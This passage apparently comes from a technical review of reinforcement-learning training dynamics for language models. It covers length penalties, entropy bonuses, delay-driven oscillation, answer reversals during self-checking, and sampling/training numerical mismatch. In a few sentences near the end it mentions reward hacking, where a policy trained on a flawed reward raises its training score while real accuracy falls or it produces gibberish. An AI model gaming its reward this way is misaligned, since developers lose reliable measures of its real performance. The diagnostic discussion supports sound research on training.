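R × 1 / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the group's current average. During 400 steps of training, responses first grew and then shrank. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average response length went from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 90.6 and doubled the response length.

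Length rose once and then fell once. Li and colleagues explain that the policy first used extra length to improve its answers, then trimmed them once quality had stabilized. The size of α supports this explanation. It was 0.00133 in the chat runs, so the length factor changes the reward by only about 0.001 when two excellent answers differ in length by the group's average. Length can therefore determine which answer gets the higher reward only when their quality scores are nearly equal, which becomes more common as scores approach their maximum of 1.

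The average ℓ̄ also makes this a penalty that adapts to the policy's recent behavior, like the batch-level balancing of Tu and colleagues or the adaptive length bonus of Lee and colleagues. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, adapt a reward to entropy instead. In their token-level method, each token of a correct response earns a bonus of

0.1 × d × H / (sum of H over the correct responses)

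where H is the entropy at that position and d is the number of correct responses long enough to reach it. With two correct responses and entropies of 0.9 and 0.3, the bonuses are 0.15 and 0.05. If both entropies were ten times smaller, the bonuses would be the same, so the incentive to stay uncertain doesn't fade as entropy falls. In the runs with this bonus, entropy dipped and then rebounded, whereas it collapsed under DAPO. Tan and colleagues describe a single rebound, with no second fall.

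### How delay produces swings

An opposing force can start oscillation when its correction is based on old information. If the force responds immediately and gently, the policy returns to a steady level.

Let x be the amount by which response length exceeds its target, in any convenient unit. Suppose each update corrects length according to the previous measurement instead of the current one:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g · x(t−1)

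where g is the strength of the correction. The table starts each sequence at 1, 1. It is an illustration of the arithmetic and does not describe an observed training run.

| Step | g = 0.2 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0 | −1 | −1.40 |
| 5 | 0.44 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.16 |
| 6 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.52 |
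| 7 | 0.23 | −0.125 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | 1.29 |

With g at 0.5, length reaches its target at step 4, but the next correction responds to the excess of 0.5 measured at step 3 and pushes length below the target. Each swing in this column is a quarter the size of the one before. In general, length returns smoothly to its target when g is at most 0.25 and oscillates when g is larger. The swings shrink when g is below 1, stay the same size when g is 1, and grow when g is above 1.

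The delay causes the overshoot. If the correction used the current measurement, a g of 0.5 would give 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, without ever crossing the target. Longer delays make even weak corrections unstable. If the correction responds to the measurement from ten steps earlier, swings appear once g exceeds about 0.035 and grow over time once it exceeds about 0.15.

A reward that depends on a moving average, such as Lee and colleagues' bonus, introduces delay into training. Developers add a much longer delay when they adjust a weight by hand after each evaluation. Batch-level balancing has little delay because it calculates the correction from the same batch it corrects.

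GRPO could also make overshooting more likely. Suppose the reward falls with distance from a target length and all the responses in a group are too long. Since the advantages don't depend on the absolute level of reward, a group that averages 50 tokens too long gets the same advantages as one that averages 1,000 tokens too long, if their lengths have the same spread. The pressure to shorten responses weakens only when some fall below the target.

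### A penalty that switches on and off

Developers can also build the reversals into the reward. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model, to judge solutions to programming problems. If a program is wrong, Arbiter is supposed to find an input that makes it fail. As responses grew longer during training, they became slower and more expensive to generate, so Deng and colleagues added a length penalty.

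The penalty subtracts 0.6 from a response's reward if three conditions hold:

- The response earned at least 0.9 out of a usual maximum of 1.
- It is longer than three quarters of the best-scoring responses in its group.
- At least a quarter of the group shares the top reward.

In a hypothetical group of 16 responses with eight successes that each score 1.0, the two longest successes would drop to 0.4. They would still score higher than a response that correctly called the program wrong but failed to break it, which earns about 0.2. The last condition protects rare successes on hard problems.

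While the penalty is on, its length threshold falls as successful responses get shorter. When Deng and colleagues left the penalty on continuously, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the median number of turns from 10 to 7. The share of faulty programs that the policy could break fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. They therefore alternated phases with and without the penalty to allow longer attempts.

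Alternating the penalty shortened responses, reduced timeouts and avoided a late decline in the mean reward, compared with a run that continued from the same checkpoint without length control. This comparison shows that some control helped, but the evidence for pausing the penalty comes from the separate run that applied it continuously.

If responses lengthen in every pause, the schedule itself will make response length oscillate. Doubling the duration of each phase would show whether a swing comes from switching between phases or from a delayed correction elsewhere in training. A swing caused by the switching would take twice as long, while one caused by the delay would keep roughly its old period.

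### Changes of mind within one response

A policy can also reverse itself within a single response, even if its accuracy during training is steady. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reproduced DAPO training on Qwen2.5-32B and found that some responses reached a correct result, started to check it, and changed it to a wrong one. The team calls this an "Oops Moment", in contrast to the "Aha Moment" in which a model corrects its own error. In one example, the policy double-checked a correct result, introduced a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs that was not part of the problem, and wrongly answered 15.

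An accurate reward can encourage this habit. Suppose checking corrects 20% of wrong first answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. If half of the first answers are right, checking raises accuracy by 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points, and training should reinforce it. If 90% are right, checking lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Checking starts to lower accuracy once more than 80% of first answers are right, and training should then begin to discourage it. Even with a fixed reward, the frequency of checking in this invented case would rise and then fall once.

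GRPO's uniform advantage blurs the lesson, because it penalizes the correct derivation along with the change of mind.

Oscillation within a response means that the policy moves back and forth between answers, so a single change from right to wrong does not count. Final accuracy and response length cannot distinguish the two, so developers would have to extract each intermediate answer and count the changes. They could then see how often checking helps and how often it does harm.

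### Instability that the reward did not cause

A curve can be unstable even when the reward is sound, because the optimizer, which turns each gradient into a change in the model's weights, can overshoot if its steps are too large. In the equation above, even without a delay, each correction moves length past the target when g is between 1 and 2.

Numerical differences between the programs used in training are another possible cause. One program usually generates the rollouts and another calculates the updates. Both hold the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. If the sampling program gives a token 1% and the training program gives it 0.8%, the ratio of the training probability to the sampling probability is 0.8. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues,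 2026) defines the mismatch at each training step as the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens.

The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its components for each token. The model was trained on the mathematics problems from *DAPO*, with 16 responses per problem. Under ordinary GRPO, the mismatch grew during training even though the two programs received the same weights at every step.

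Dong and colleagues then changed the update without changing the reward. Truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio, capped at a limit, slowed the growth of the mismatch and the decline in entropy, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved. Tighter clipping, which is meant to stabilize training, made the mismatch grow faster. The abnormal growth did not appear with GSPO, which clips whole responses.

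To test for a causal link, they distorted the stable GSPO setup by multiplying the weight of every token with a probability below 10% by 1.2, 2 or 3. Even a factor of 1.2 made the mismatch grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. Performance deteriorated and did not recover. Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens had a similar effect, but random weights that averaged 1 did not, so the damage came from a consistent bias and not from noise alone.

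Dong and colleagues conclude that mismatch biases the update and that the biased update increases the mismatch. This loop amplifies a disturbance instead of opposing it, which fits their observation that collapse was often irreversible. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent it. Their results therefore offer another possible explanation for falls in performance, but they explain regular swings less well. The results come from one model, and Dong and colleagues caution that other mechanisms may contribute.

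The next table lists checks that could distinguish this cause from a faulty reward. Dong and colleagues ran the first three, and the other two follow from the earlier cases.

| Check | Expected if the reward is at fault | Expected if mismatch is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Record the mismatch at every step | No abnormal rise before the failure | Rises before or along with the failure |
| Correct for the mismatch, same reward | Failure remains | Failure slows or disappears |
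| Change the clipping, same reward | Little consistent effect | Growth of the mismatch changes |
| Remove the suspect reward term, same update | Failure disappears | Failure remains |
| Compare training reward with held-out accuracy | Reward can rise while accuracy falls | Both tend to fall |

The recorded mismatch is the weakest of these checks. Dong and colleagues found that the two programs disagree most about unlikely tokens, so a large mismatch could be the result of a bad reward that has trained the policy to produce gibberish. It is more informative to change one component and rerun the training, preferably with several random seeds.

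Lowering the learning rate, a common response to an unstable curve, does not reveal what caused the instability. Smaller steps can reduce overshooting, but they also reduce g in the delay equation and slow down reward hacking. A run that stops oscillating at a lower learning rate could have had any of these problems.

The burst of long responses in the run by Mule and colleagues would be a good candidate for such checks. Their reward gave no bonus for length, and they used separate software for sampling and training. Repeating the run with the same reward and a correction for the mismatch between sampling and training would show whether the burst depended on that mismatch.
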